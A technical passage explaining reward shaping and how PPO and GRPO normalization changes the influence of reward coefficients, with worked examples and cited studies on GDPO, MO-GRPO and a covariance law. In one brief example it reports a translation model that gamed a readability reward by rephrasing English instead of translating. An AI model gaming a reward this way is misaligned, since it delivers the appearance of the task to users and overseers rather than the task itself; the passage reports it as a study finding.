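This is the error of a learner that receives no shaping but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every entry in its table. Given the same experience, the two learners make identical updates. They also choose actions with identical probabilities if their choices depend only on differences between Q-values in a state, as they do under most common exploration rules.

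With a coefficient $c$ on the shaping term, the table therefore starts at $c\,\Phi$, and starting values strongly affect how the agent explores. According to Wiewiora, a learner whose estimates start too low may need time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal even once, while one that starts with optimistic estimates needs only polynomial time in a deterministic environment.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, work out how large a potential can be before it misleads the first updates. In their simplest case, the goal gives a reward of 1, every other step gives 0 and all Q-values start at 0, so the potential should stay between 0 and 1. Suppose it reaches 1 next to the goal and the designer multiplies it by 5. Because the potential is 0 at the end of the episode, the last step of the first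 successful run gives a reward of $1 - 5 = -4$. Q-learning then lowers its estimate for the action that reached the goal and tries something else. The optimal policy hasn't changed, because waiting next to the goal forever would give a total reward of $-5$, but the learner must discover that first.

Tuning the coefficient can't fix some faults in potential-based shaping. With a discount factor of 0.95, moving from a potential of 0.80 to 0.82 earns a shaping reward of $0.95 \times 0.82 - 0.80 = -0.021$, so the agent receives a small penalty for making progress. A larger coefficient increases the penalty. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by making the potential grow exponentially.

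Even adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state, which cannot affect the optimal policy, made a large difference in their experiments. In a grid where the agent earned 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, they tried three starting Q-values, and for each one only the matching constant led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. They found a similar effect with deep Q-networks, which replace the table of Q-values with a neural network. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and loses 1 on every step, only two of the constants they tried led to reliable solutions, and the better one cancelled the loss on each step.

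Because of the constant, setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode can also be harmful during training. In a version of the grid where every step gave a reward of −1, the matching constants made the potentials strongly negative, so the jump to zero gave a large reward wherever the episode ended. Some runs kept returning to a state where an earlier episode had run out of time, and they never learned to reach the goal. Others solved the task quickly, even though the theorem applied equally to both groups.

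### Fading the bonus out

A designer with a useful bonus that isn't potential-based might apply it early in training and then reduce its coefficient to zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) adopts this approach after finding an error in dynamic potential-based advice, a method published in 2015. That method learned a potential from any bonus the designer supplied and was supposed to leave the optimal policy unchanged, but its proof corrected for the potential at the start of training when it should have used the current one. In a grid of four squares with a bonus for moving away from the goal, the method failed to find the optimal policy. A corrected version found it, but learned more slowly than an agent with no bonus, even when the bonus was a good one.

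Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the task reward. The agent learns separate values for the task and the advice, and chooses actions using the task values plus the weighted advice values. The weight on the advice starts at 1 and falls by $1/C$ after each episode, reaching zero after $C$ episodes. After that, the agent uses only the task values, so bad advice can delay learning but not change what is optimal. With good advice, an agent using PIES learned faster than one without shaping on a larger grid and on a pole-balancing task.

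The designer still has to tune $C$. In the four-square grid, the best setting was $C = 5$ for bad advice and $C = 50$ for good advice, and Behboudian and colleagues knew whether the advice was good or bad when they chose the setting. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is has to guess how long to trust it.

Fading a potential-based term needs care too, because a changing coefficient can stop the potentials from cancelling. Suppose the agent moves from a potential of 0 to 10 while the coefficient is 1, then returns when it has dropped to 0.5. Ignoring discounting, it earns 10, pays back 5 and keeps 5. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the form that restores the guarantee:

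$$\gamma\,w_{k+1}\,\Phi(s') - w_k\,\Phi(s)$$

Here $w_k$ is the coefficient at step $k$. The agent now earns 5 on arrival and loses 5 on leaving. This follows from a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko, under which the potential can change during training if each state has the same potential when the agent leaves it as when it arrived. None of the scheduled methods that Bahrpeyma selected for comparison pairs its coefficients this way. Algorithms that reuse stored experience can also break the pairing if they update the potential of the state the agent reached but not of the one it left.

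Preserving the optimal policy can also remove the benefit of the bonus. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested PIES and two potential-based methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game where points are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. One potential-based method adds the bonus during an episode and subtracts all of it on the last step, and the other can subtract it after a set delay. None of the three did better than the ordinary bonus, which isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

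Their own method, ADOPS, changes the bonus only where it would alter which actions are best. It estimates the task return and the bonus return separately. If the bonus would make a worse action look as good as the best one, ADOPS lowers it just enough to prevent that. Some actions can still earn more bonus than others, which potential-based shaping rules out. This is consistent with the converse that Ng and colleagues proved, because ADOPS relies on what the agent has learned about the environment. That reliance also weakens the guarantee in practice, since the proof of the ideal version uses exact values and a real agent has only estimates. In the game, ADOPS did better than the ordinary bonus.

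### Potential-based shaping in a single language model response

For a language model that answers a prompt once, the theorem has a surprisingly strong consequence. The prompt $x$ is the starting state, the response is the only action, and the episode then ends. With no discounting and zero potential at the end, the shaping reward is

$$F = 0 - \Phi(x) = -\Phi(x)$$

The shaping term adds the same amount to every response to the prompt, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, whatever the coefficient. Adding a constant also leaves the standard deviation unchanged. In PPO, the learned value function can absorb the constant, though the constant may add noise until then.

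Giving each partial response its own potential doesn't help if GRPO assigns one score to the whole response, because the intermediate potentials cancel and the changes from token to token still add up to $-\Phi(x)$. These changes could help an algorithm that uses a separate reward for each token, by showing which parts of a response made success more likely. Bahrpeyma cites *Dense Reward for Free*, a 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues, which spreads the final score over the tokens and proves that this is equivalent to potential-based shaping.

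If a designer instead gave finished responses nonzero potentials, $\Phi$ could be any score for a response, including its length, and the shaping term would be an ordinary reward term without the guarantee.

The theorem's guarantee therefore covers no term that can affect GRPO in this setting. Whether such a term's coefficient changes the best response depends on what the model can produce. In the running example, a correct answer within the length limit earns $1 + w$ and is the best response at any positive $w$. If the model can solve a problem only by exceeding the limit, a long correct answer earns 1 and a short wrong one earns $w$, so the wrong answer becomes the best response once $w$ exceeds 1.

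## How PPO and GRPO rescale reward coefficients

The best policy for a weighted sum depends only on the reward the designer wrote, but the policy that training produces also depends on how the algorithm changes that reward before each update. PPO and GRPO both rescale it, usually by dividing by a standard deviation, which can cancel or exaggerate a change to the coefficients.

### Multiplying every coefficient by ten in PPO

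If a designer multiplies every coefficient in a walking robot's reward by 10, the ratios between the terms stay the same, and so does the best policy. In a plain policy-gradient method, every update would become ten times larger, but a typical PPO implementation has several steps that remove the factor of 10.

The earliest is reward scaling. The program keeps a running discounted sum of the rewards and divides each new reward by the standard deviation of that sum. If all the rewards are ten times larger, so is the standard deviation, and the scaled rewards stay the same.

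Advantage normalization has the same effect at a later step. In each minibatch, PPO subtracts the mean advantage and divides by the standard deviation. Advantages of 2, 4, 6 and 8 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do advantages of 20, 40, 60 and 80.

Most implementations then shrink any gradient longer than a set limit to that limit, so making an already too-long gradient ten times longer doesn't change the result. The usual optimizer, Adam, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. If every gradient in the run is ten times larger, Adam takes the same steps, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the denominator.

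The value function also has to predict returns that are ten times larger. PopArt, a method from 2016, trains it on normalized returns. When the mean or standard deviation of the returns changes, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same.

With all these steps in place, multiplying every coefficient by 10 changes almost nothing. Reward scaling alone cancels the factor of 10 if it applies to the whole reward, because the later steps then receive the same numbers as before.

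### Where the overall scale still matters

Many implementations leave out one or more of these steps, and then the reward scale can matter a lot. A new value function usually predicts returns close to zero. If the real returns are in the hundreds, it needs many updates to reach them, because Adam limits the size of each step. Until then, the baseline subtracts little, so the advantages are mostly raw returns. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) offers a similar explanation for its finding that reward scaling more than doubled the average reward on three simulated robots, Humanoid, Walker and Hopper.

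Larger rewards can also slow policy learning through the value loss, the squared error of the value function. Suppose the policy and the value function share a network, and their gradients are at right angles with lengths of 0.3 and 0.4. Their combined length is 0.5, so a clipping limit of 0.5 leaves them unchanged. Multiplying the rewards by 10 makes the value gradient about ten times longer at the start of training, while advantage normalization holds the policy gradient at 0.3. The combined length is now about 4, so clipping cuts both gradients to about an eighth of their length, reducing the policy gradient to about 0.04.

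Without normalization, multiplying the rewards by 10 also reduces the entropy bonus to a tenth of its relative weight. Advantage normalization prevents this, but it ties the bonus to the spread of the advantages. With a standard deviation of $\sigma$, an entropy $H$ and an entropy coefficient $c$, the update follows

$$\frac{A}{\sigma} + cH = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,(A + c\,\sigma H)$$

so in the units of the original reward, the coefficient on the bonus is $c\sigma$. If the spread falls from 1 to 0.1 as the policy settles down, a coefficient of 0.01 acts like 0.001.

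GRPO puts the KL penalty outside the normalized reward, and the same algebra applies to it. On a prompt where half the responses earn 1 and half earn 0, the standard deviation is 0.5, so a penalty coefficient of 0.04 acts like 0.02. On a prompt where only one response in 16 earns a different reward from the rest, it acts like 0.01. When the penalty is part of the reward, as is usual in PPO for language models, larger reward coefficients still weaken it.

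Researchers have long known that reward scale affects training. Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, rescaled the rewards for another algorithm, DDPG, and found large effects that differed between tasks. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) traced much of PPO's lead over an earlier algorithm to implementation details, including reward scaling. Andrychowicz and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robotics tasks and found that normalizing the value function's targets helped on most of the tasks and hurt on one, while normalizing advantages made little difference.

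Newer tests also had mixed results. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), the original PPO could not perform well across very different reward scales with the same settings, but a modified version could. The most useful change was making the value function predict a compressed return, $\text{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$, which turns 100 into 4.6 and 1,000 into 6.9. The modified version matched the original on Atari games but did worse on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks.

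Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, ran variants of PPO more than 4.3 million times on simulated robots. For each variant, they compared the score from tuning its settings separately for each task with the score from the best single setting for all tasks. A wide gap means the variant relies heavily on tuning. The kinds of normalization that raised the tuned score also widened the gap, and the others had little effect on performance. These results count against the common view that normalization makes PPO easier to tune, although the experiments varied the algorithm's settings rather than the reward coefficients.

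### The effective weight of a reward term

Changing one coefficient and leaving the others alone does alter the update, but the size of the change depends on how much each term varies. The calculation is simplest for GRPO. Take one group of responses with total reward $S = w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_n r_n$. Let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of term $k$ within the group, and let

$$z_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\sigma_k}$$

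be the term's standardized value, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The total differs from its own mean by the sum of $w_k \sigma_k z_k$ over all the terms. GRPO divides this by $\sigma_S$, the standard deviation of the total, so the advantage is

$$A = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_S}\, z_k$$

The fraction in front of $z_k$ is the effective weight of term $k$. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) proves this formula. The designer chooses $w_k$, but $\sigma_k$ depends on the responses the policy produces.

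In the running example, each term is 1 or 0. If a share $p$ of the responses earn such a term, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Suppose that 8 of 16 responses are correct and 15 are within the length limit. The standard deviation is 0.5 for correctness and 0.24 for length, so equal coefficients act as about 2 to 1. The ratio changes with the number of responses that meet the limit:

| Responses within the limit | Spread of length term | Correctness to length, equal coefficients |
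|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 12 of 16 | 0.43 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 15 of 16 | 0.24 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 16 of 16 | 0 | Length has no influence |

As a policy learns to write shorter responses, it moves down this table. The effective weight of the length term falls, even though its coefficient stays at 1.

The effective weight describes a term's influence across the whole group, so it can be small even when the term has a large effect on one response. In the group with 15 short responses, the overlong one still loses a full point. If it is correct, it has the same total reward as a short wrong answer, and both receive an advantage of −0.88.

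A term with a positive coefficient can even end up with negative influence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculate the correlation between each term and the advantage. When all coefficients are 1 and the group is large, it is

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} \text{Cov}(r_k, r_j)}{\sigma_k\,\sigma_S}$$

If the reward terms are uncorrelated, each term's correlation with the advantage equals its effective weight. If two terms have coefficients of 1, standard deviations of 1 and 5, and a correlation of −0.5, the smaller term's correlation with the advantage is −0.33, so the update tends to favour responses that do worse on that term. The designer would have to raise its coefficient above 2.5 to make the correlation positive.

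### When one term stops varying

The formula also explains why the length coefficient $w$ cancels when every response in a group is correct. If all 16 responses are correct and one is too long, the correctness reward doesn't vary, so the standard deviation of the total reward is $w$ times that of the length term. The long response gets an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others gets +0.26, whether $w$ is 1 or 0.01.

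$w$ now affects the advantages only through a small constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. At $w = 0.01$, the total has a standard deviation of 0.0024, so a constant of 0.000001 shrinks the advantages by 0.04% and a constant of 0.0001 by 4%.

Groups like this become common as a policy improves. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time and the responses are independent, all 16 are correct in about 19% of groups, rising to 85% if it solves the problem 99% of the time. This may partly explain why halving the length coefficient barely changed the share of overlong responses in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

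Girgis and colleagues used GRPO to train policies in a simple grid world where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid lava. They tested nine coefficients between 0 and 1 for the lava penalty, and the smallest positive one, 0.01, already reduced steps onto lava almost to the minimum. This may be because, when every attempt in a group reaches the goal, their rewards differ only in the lava penalty, so its coefficient cancels in the formula.

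This affects PPO less because PPO usually normalizes over a batch that mixes many prompts or situations. As long as some responses in the batch are wrong, correctness contributes to the standard deviation, and a length coefficient of 0.01 remains small next to it.

### How one coefficient changes another term's influence

Because all the terms share the denominator $\sigma_S$, changing one coefficient changes the effective weights of the others. Suppose correctness and length are uncorrelated in a group and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. With coefficients of 1, each has an effective weight of 0.71. Tripling the length coefficient raises length's effective weight only to 0.95, but lowers correctness's effective weight to 0.32.

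Within this group, length now has three times the effective weight of correctness, as the designer intended. But the change also affects how much each prompt contributes to learning correctness when GRPO adds up the updates from different prompts. Suppose every response to a second prompt is already within the limit. Correctness has an effective weight of 1 there, whatever the length coefficient. This was 1.4 times its weight on the first prompt before the length coefficient was tripled, and is 3.2 times its weight there afterwards. The learning of correctness has therefore shifted towards prompts on which the responses were already short.

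Girgis and colleagues give the general result in their Theorem 4.1, which states how GRPO's whole update responds to a change in one coefficient. For the effective weight of a term $j$, the same calculation shows that a small increase in the coefficient of another term $k$ changes it at the rate

$$-\,\frac{w_j\,\sigma_j\;\text{Cov}(S, r_k)}{\sigma_S^3}$$

Increasing the coefficient of term $k$ reduces the effective weight of every other term if term $k$ tends to rise with the total reward, and increases it if term $k$ tends to fall as the total rises.

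Conflicting terms can make the denominator very small. Suppose 8 responses are correct but too long and the other 8 are short but wrong. If both coefficients are 1, all 16 responses have a total reward of 1. If a third term then rewards tidy formatting with a coefficient of 0.01, and only one response misses it, that 0.01 difference determines all the advantages, and the untidy response gets −3.87. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives this as a reason not to normalize the sum, since a shared denominator near zero can magnify noise.

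The coupling is a particular problem for the method that Girgis and colleagues study, which adjusts the coefficients during training to keep each behaviour within a stated limit. An adjustment meant to enforce one limit also interferes with the others. Girgis and colleagues therefore normalize each term separately, which gave better results on driving and grade-school mathematics than normalizing the sum.

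### Different totals, identical advantages

Dividing by a standard deviation also removes differences in reward scale between groups. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two responses and two reward terms that are each 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, it assigns the same advantages, even though the better response meets both goals instead of one.

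When a group has only two responses, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of their rewards leaves only the sign of the difference. In larger groups, GRPO preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, but a group with large gaps still gets no more total weight than a group with small ones.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *BalCapRL*, a paper on image captions. They prove that GRPO gives two responses in a group the same advantage if their total rewards are equal, even if one caption is accurate but incomplete and the other is complete but inaccurate. This is less clearly a fault, because the equal advantages follow from the reward as written. A designer who adds accuracy and completeness with equal coefficients has chosen to let a gain in one make up for an equal loss in the other.

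The simplest way to preserve the size of reward differences is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, does this so that very easy and very hard questions don't get extra weight. Totals of 0 and 1 then give advantages of −0.5 and +0.5, and totals of 0 and 2 give −1 and +1. The coefficient also scales the advantage again when every response is correct. The single overlong response among 16 gets $-0.94w$, which is −0.94 at $w = 1$ and about −0.01 at $w = 0.01$.

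### Normalizing each term separately

Liu and colleagues propose a different solution, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO). It standardizes each term within the group before applying the coefficients:

$$A = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_n z_n$$

It then subtracts the batch mean from the advantages and divides by the batch standard deviation, so that the advantages don't grow as the designer adds reward terms. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

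In the example with two responses, GDPO's advantages before the batch step are ±0.71 when the better response meets one more goal and ±1.41 when it meets two. With equal coefficients, GDPO can't separate three responses whose first reward term is (1, 1, 0) and whose second is (0, 0, 1), although Liu and colleagues suggest it can. The two terms add up to 1 for every response, so their standardized values are opposite and cancel.

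They tested the methods on tool calling, in which a language model has to request the right external program with the right inputs. The format reward was 1 if the response had the required structure and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 4,000 examples, with four responses per question, and averaged the results of five runs:

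| Training method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead over GRPO was smaller, at 40.9% to 39.2% for accuracy and 82.2% to 81.6% for format.

Liu and colleagues attribute the 0% to unstable training, but the scales of the two rewards suggest a simpler explanation. Rewards within a group differ by at most 1 when the responses differ only in format, but by up to 6 when they differ in correctness. GRPO's division scales both groups to the same size. Without it, groups that differ in correctness dominate the batch and format has little influence, as the written coefficients imply. The comparison used only one set of coefficients, so a larger format coefficient might have solved the problem.

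A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO solved 29.4% of AIME math problems, compared with 23.1% when trained with GRPO, and exceeded the length limit less often. The correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO.

Ichihara and colleagues earlier proposed the same separate normalization in MO-GRPO, without coefficients or a batch step. They prove that when $K$ terms are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, so all have equal influence. They also prove that multiplying a reward term by a positive number leaves the advantages in the same order, because standardizing the term removes the number. A coefficient written inside a reward function therefore has no effect. It has an effect only if it multiplies the standardized term, as it does in GDPO.

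One test simulated a choice among 50 actions with three reward terms, whose random noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO and Dr. GRPO improved the two less noisy terms slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three. On average, the same actions scored best on all three terms, so the experiment shows that a noisy term can slow or prevent improvement on less noisy ones, but not how the methods handle trade-offs between terms.

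One experiment trained language models to translate English into Japanese that was both accurate and easy to read. The readability score varied more than the accuracy score. GRPO raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model rephrased the English sentence in English instead of translating it, and earned a readability score of 0.99. With MO-GRPO, readability was 0.69 and accuracy was 0.66. A separate AI judge preferred the MO-GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for GRPO and 43% for Dr. GRPO.

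Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, describe the same technique under a third name. When they trained a model to identify aircraft, flowers and cars, it raised accuracy by 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points over GRPO. They argue that the format reward reaches its maximum early and then dominates the total. But a term that is the same for every response cancels out of the advantages, so the improvement must have another source, perhaps the earlier period when the format reward still varied between responses.

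### How separate normalization changes the objective

Separate normalization stops one coefficient from changing the influence of another, but the result is no longer the weighted sum the designer wrote. In the group with 8 correct responses and 15 within the limit, the standardized correctness is +1 or −1. The standardized length is +0.26 for a short response and −3.87 for the single long one. Suppose the length coefficient is 0.75 and the long response is correct:

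| Response | Weighted sum | Separately normalized |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, too long | 1 | $1 - 0.75 \times 3.87 = -1.90$ |
| Wrong, within limit | 0.75 | $-1 + 0.75 \times 0.26 = -0.81$ |

The correct answer has the higher weighted sum, but the wrong answer has the higher advantage after the rewards are normalized separately. The designer would have to lower the length coefficient below about 0.48 to restore the original order, and the threshold would be different in another group.

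Ichihara and colleagues write that MO-GRPO preserves the order of preferences. They prove that MO-GRPO's ranking doesn't change when the designer rescales a reward term, but that ranking may still differ from the weighted sum's. Girgis and colleagues, who also recommend normalizing reward terms separately, acknowledge that doing so doesn't preserve the original objective.

For a term that is 1 or 0, it is possible to work out what training maximizes instead. Let $p$ be the probability that a response to a given prompt earns the term. Without the division, the average update follows the gradient of $p$. In a large group, dividing by the standard deviation gives

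$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

The term therefore contributes $w$ times $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $w$ times $p$. This curve is steepest near 0 and 1, so raising the share of responses within the limit from 98% to 99% counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. A designer might want this for some purposes, such as avoiding rare safety violations, but can't simply reuse a coefficient chosen for the weighted sum.

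### Small differences and noise

Dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies every difference in a group, including random ones. Suppose a learned reward model scores four responses 7.01, 7.02, 6.99 and 6.98. After normalization, they have the same advantages as responses that score 8, 9, 6 and 5. If the reward model's scores are accurate only to within a few hundredths, the policy mostly learns noise from the first group.

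In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues treat each score as true quality plus noise. They conclude that dividing by the standard deviation helps when scores are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on general requests, using a learned reward model. Removing the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark and from 61.1% to 68.1% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard. Removing it made little difference on mathematics problems, where the reward was 1 or 0 and free of noise.

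*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error that GRPO's normalization produces. For a given amount of noise, the bound on the mean squared error of a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving their standard deviation quadruples the bound.

This can ruin a training run. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) describes training models to write fast programs for AMD's graphics processors. A program earned 0.4 if it compiled, another 1.0 if it gave correct results and up to 1.5 more for speed. Early in training, most responses in a group could score the same, so the division magnified small differences into large, unstable updates. Training collapsed, and the developers fixed it by turning normalization off. In the tool-calling experiment, the same change left the model with no correctly formatted responses. Removing the division helps when the small differences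 are noise, but does damage when they are a weak signal the policy needs to learn from.

Normalizing each reward separately, as GDPO and MO-GRPO do, can amplify noise. Suppose the standard deviation of correctness is 0.5 and a style score's is 0.01, almost all of it noise. With equal coefficients, the style score has a fiftieth of the influence of correctness under ordinary GRPO, but equal influence under GDPO and MO-GRPO.

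Adding more terms also reduces the correlation between correctness and the advantage. With five uncorrelated terms and equal coefficients, it is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training on one or a few processors, describes GDPO as an idea that failed. Controlled comparisons that favour GDPO are stronger evidence than one practitioner's verdict, but most of them used only two or three terms.

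Setting a minimum for the divisor is one way to limit the noise. Adkins and colleagues tested this in PPO, using a method from the DreamerV3 algorithm. The method divides advantages by the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles of the returns, but never by less than a threshold, so small differences stay small. Because the threshold is in reward units, the overall scale of the coefficients matters again.

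### Bonuses that depend on the other responses

Even without the division, subtracting the group's mean can weaken a coefficient when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group, as a bonus for differing from them does.

If each response in a group of two earns a bonus of $\lambda$ when the two differ, either both earn it or neither does, so the bonus always cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. In a larger group, an unusual response also raises the other responses' diversity bonuses. This raises the mean, so the unusual response loses part of the credit it should receive.

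Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that with $K$ responses per prompt, GRPO keeps only the fraction

$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

of the weight that a bonus based on pairs of responses would need to maximize the group's total reward. The fraction is 0 for two responses, 1/3 for four and 3/7 for eight, and it never reaches 1/2.

If the bonus depends only on how different two responses are, the designer can compensate by multiplying the coefficient by 3 for groups of four or by 7/3 for groups of eight, but no coefficient works for groups of two. Gao and colleagues tested groups of four with a 9-billion-parameter model that chose among four answers, and tripling the coefficient led GRPO to the policy that the theory predicted.

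If the reward multiplies quality by diversity, as Li and colleagues' reward does, no coefficient corrects the update exactly. In calculations with such rewards, the best coefficient recovered an average of 11% of the optimal objective for groups of two, 89% for groups of four and 96% for groups of eight. The loss is therefore small at common group sizes, but a diversity coefficient tuned for one group size will be wrong for another.

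## Which behaviours grow during training

Normalization determines how much a reward term counts in one update. Which behaviours the update strengthens also depends on how often the policy already produces each one and what tends to appear with it. Two behaviours rewarded with equal coefficients can therefore grow at very different speeds.

### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang (2026) prove in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* that a small training step changes the average of a reward term roughly in proportion to that term's covariance with the total reward. The covariance is positive if responses that score high on the term also tend to have high totals, and negative if they tend to have low totals.

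Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the current policy gives response $y$ to a prompt, and let $S(y)$ be that response's total reward. The step moves to the policy $q$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_q[S] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where a small step size $\eta$ keeps the new policy close to the old one. This is the KL-penalized objective from earlier, with the current policy as the reference and $1/\eta$ as the temperature, so the solution has the same form:

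$$q(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{\eta S(y)}$$

When $\eta$ is small, $e^{\eta S}$ is close to $1 + \eta S$. Since the new probabilities must still add up to 1,

$$q(y) \approx p(y)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(S(y) - \mathbb{E}_p[S])\big]$$

A response gains probability if its total is above average and loses it if its total is below. The average of reward term $r_k$ therefore changes by

$$\sum_y r_k(y)\,\big(q(y) - p(y)\big) \approx \eta\,\text{Cov}(r_k, S)$$

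The law is "first-order" because it drops terms in $\eta^2$ and higher powers. With many prompts, the change is the average of the per-prompt covariances.

For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into

$$\text{Cov}(r_k, S) = w_k\,\text{Var}(r_k) + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j\,\text{Cov}(r_k, r_j)$$

The designer chooses the coefficients, but the variances and covariances of the reward terms come from the policy's responses. A term's own coefficient multiplies only that term's variance. The other coefficients multiply its covariances with the other terms, and can push its reward down if that reward tends to be low when the others are high.

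PPO and GRPO don't take exactly this step, because clipping removes some parts of the update. But Lu and Jiang prove that if the removed part is small enough, a term that would have improved without clipping doesn't get worse.

### Correctness and brevity on one prompt

Suppose a policy answers a hard problem correctly 5% of the time and stays within the length limit 50% of the time. Correct answers tend to be longer, so only 31% of them are within the limit, compared with 51% of incorrect answers. The rewards and coefficients are the same as in the running example, with $w$ as the coefficient on length.

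The variance of correctness is $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$ and the variance of shortness is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. A response is both correct and short with probability $0.05 \times 0.31 = 0.0155$, so their covariance is $0.0155 - 0.05 \times 0.5 = -0.0095$. Correctness therefore grows by $0.0475 - 0.0095w$ per unit of step size, and shortness by $0.25w - 0.0095$.

| Length coefficient $w$ | Speed of correctness | Speed of shortness | Shortness relative to correctness |
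|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.038 | 0.241 | 6.3 times as fast |
| 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.116 | 2.7 times as fast |
| 0.22 | 0.045 | 0.045 | About equal |

In this example, correctness and length grow at different speeds when their coefficients are equal, and halving the length coefficient doesn't make the speeds equal. Correctness would fall if $w$ were above 5. These thresholds apply only to this prompt at this point in training. Equal coefficients would give equal speeds if the policy solved the problem half the time and correctness were unrelated to length.

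Halving $w$ mostly slows the growth of shortness and speeds up the growth of correctness by only about an eighth. GRPO also divides both growth rates by the standard deviation of the total reward, which leaves their ratio unchanged. But that standard deviation is smaller at $w = 0.5$, so under GRPO halving $w$ makes correctness grow almost 1.9 times as fast as before.

The formula for $q$ also shows what many such steps would do to a policy that could adjust the probability of every response separately, because repeated steps with the same reward add up to one large step:

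| Total step size | Correct, $w = 1$ | Short, $w = 1$ | Correct, $w = 0.5$ | Short, $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 72% | 11% | 61% |
| 3 | 41% | 93% | 44% | 75% |
| 5 | 83% | 99% | 84% | 86% |

With equal coefficients, the policy learns to be brief before it learns to be correct, but correctness never declines. A designer who stopped the run early would get short, mostly wrong answers and might conclude that the length coefficient was too high, although training longer would have helped more than lowering it.

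Rare behaviours start slowly because their rewards have low variance. A reward that half the responses earn has a variance of 0.25, while a reward that one response in a thousand earns has a variance of about 0.001. The designer would need a coefficient about 250 times larger on the rare reward to give both behaviours the same initial speed. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls such patterns rich-get-richer dynamics and uses them to argue that the policy's condition before reinforcement learning deserves attention.

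Sampling makes correctness even harder to learn early in training. When 5% of responses are correct, 44% of groups of 16 contain no correct response. Those groups give no training signal about correctness, though most still give one about length. A behaviour that the policy never produces has zero variance and zero covariance, so no coefficient can make it grow.

### Nine ways to combine the same rewards

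The weighted sum may be the cause, in which case another way of combining the terms might avoid the problem. Lu and Jiang compared nine existing methods on language models. Five of the methods combine the rewards. These include the plain weighted sum, Tchebycheff scalarization and a method with Lagrange multipliers, which raise the coefficient on a requirement until the policy meets it. The other four compute a separate gradient for each objective and combine the gradients.

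The main task was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, with a fifth held back for testing. The models earned one point for a correct answer, one for clarity and one for conciseness. A response counted as clear if it put an answer in the required box and showed signs of step-by-step structure, such as numbered items or words like "first" and "then". It counted as concise if it was shorter than the average of all training responses so far, so the threshold fell as responses got shorter.

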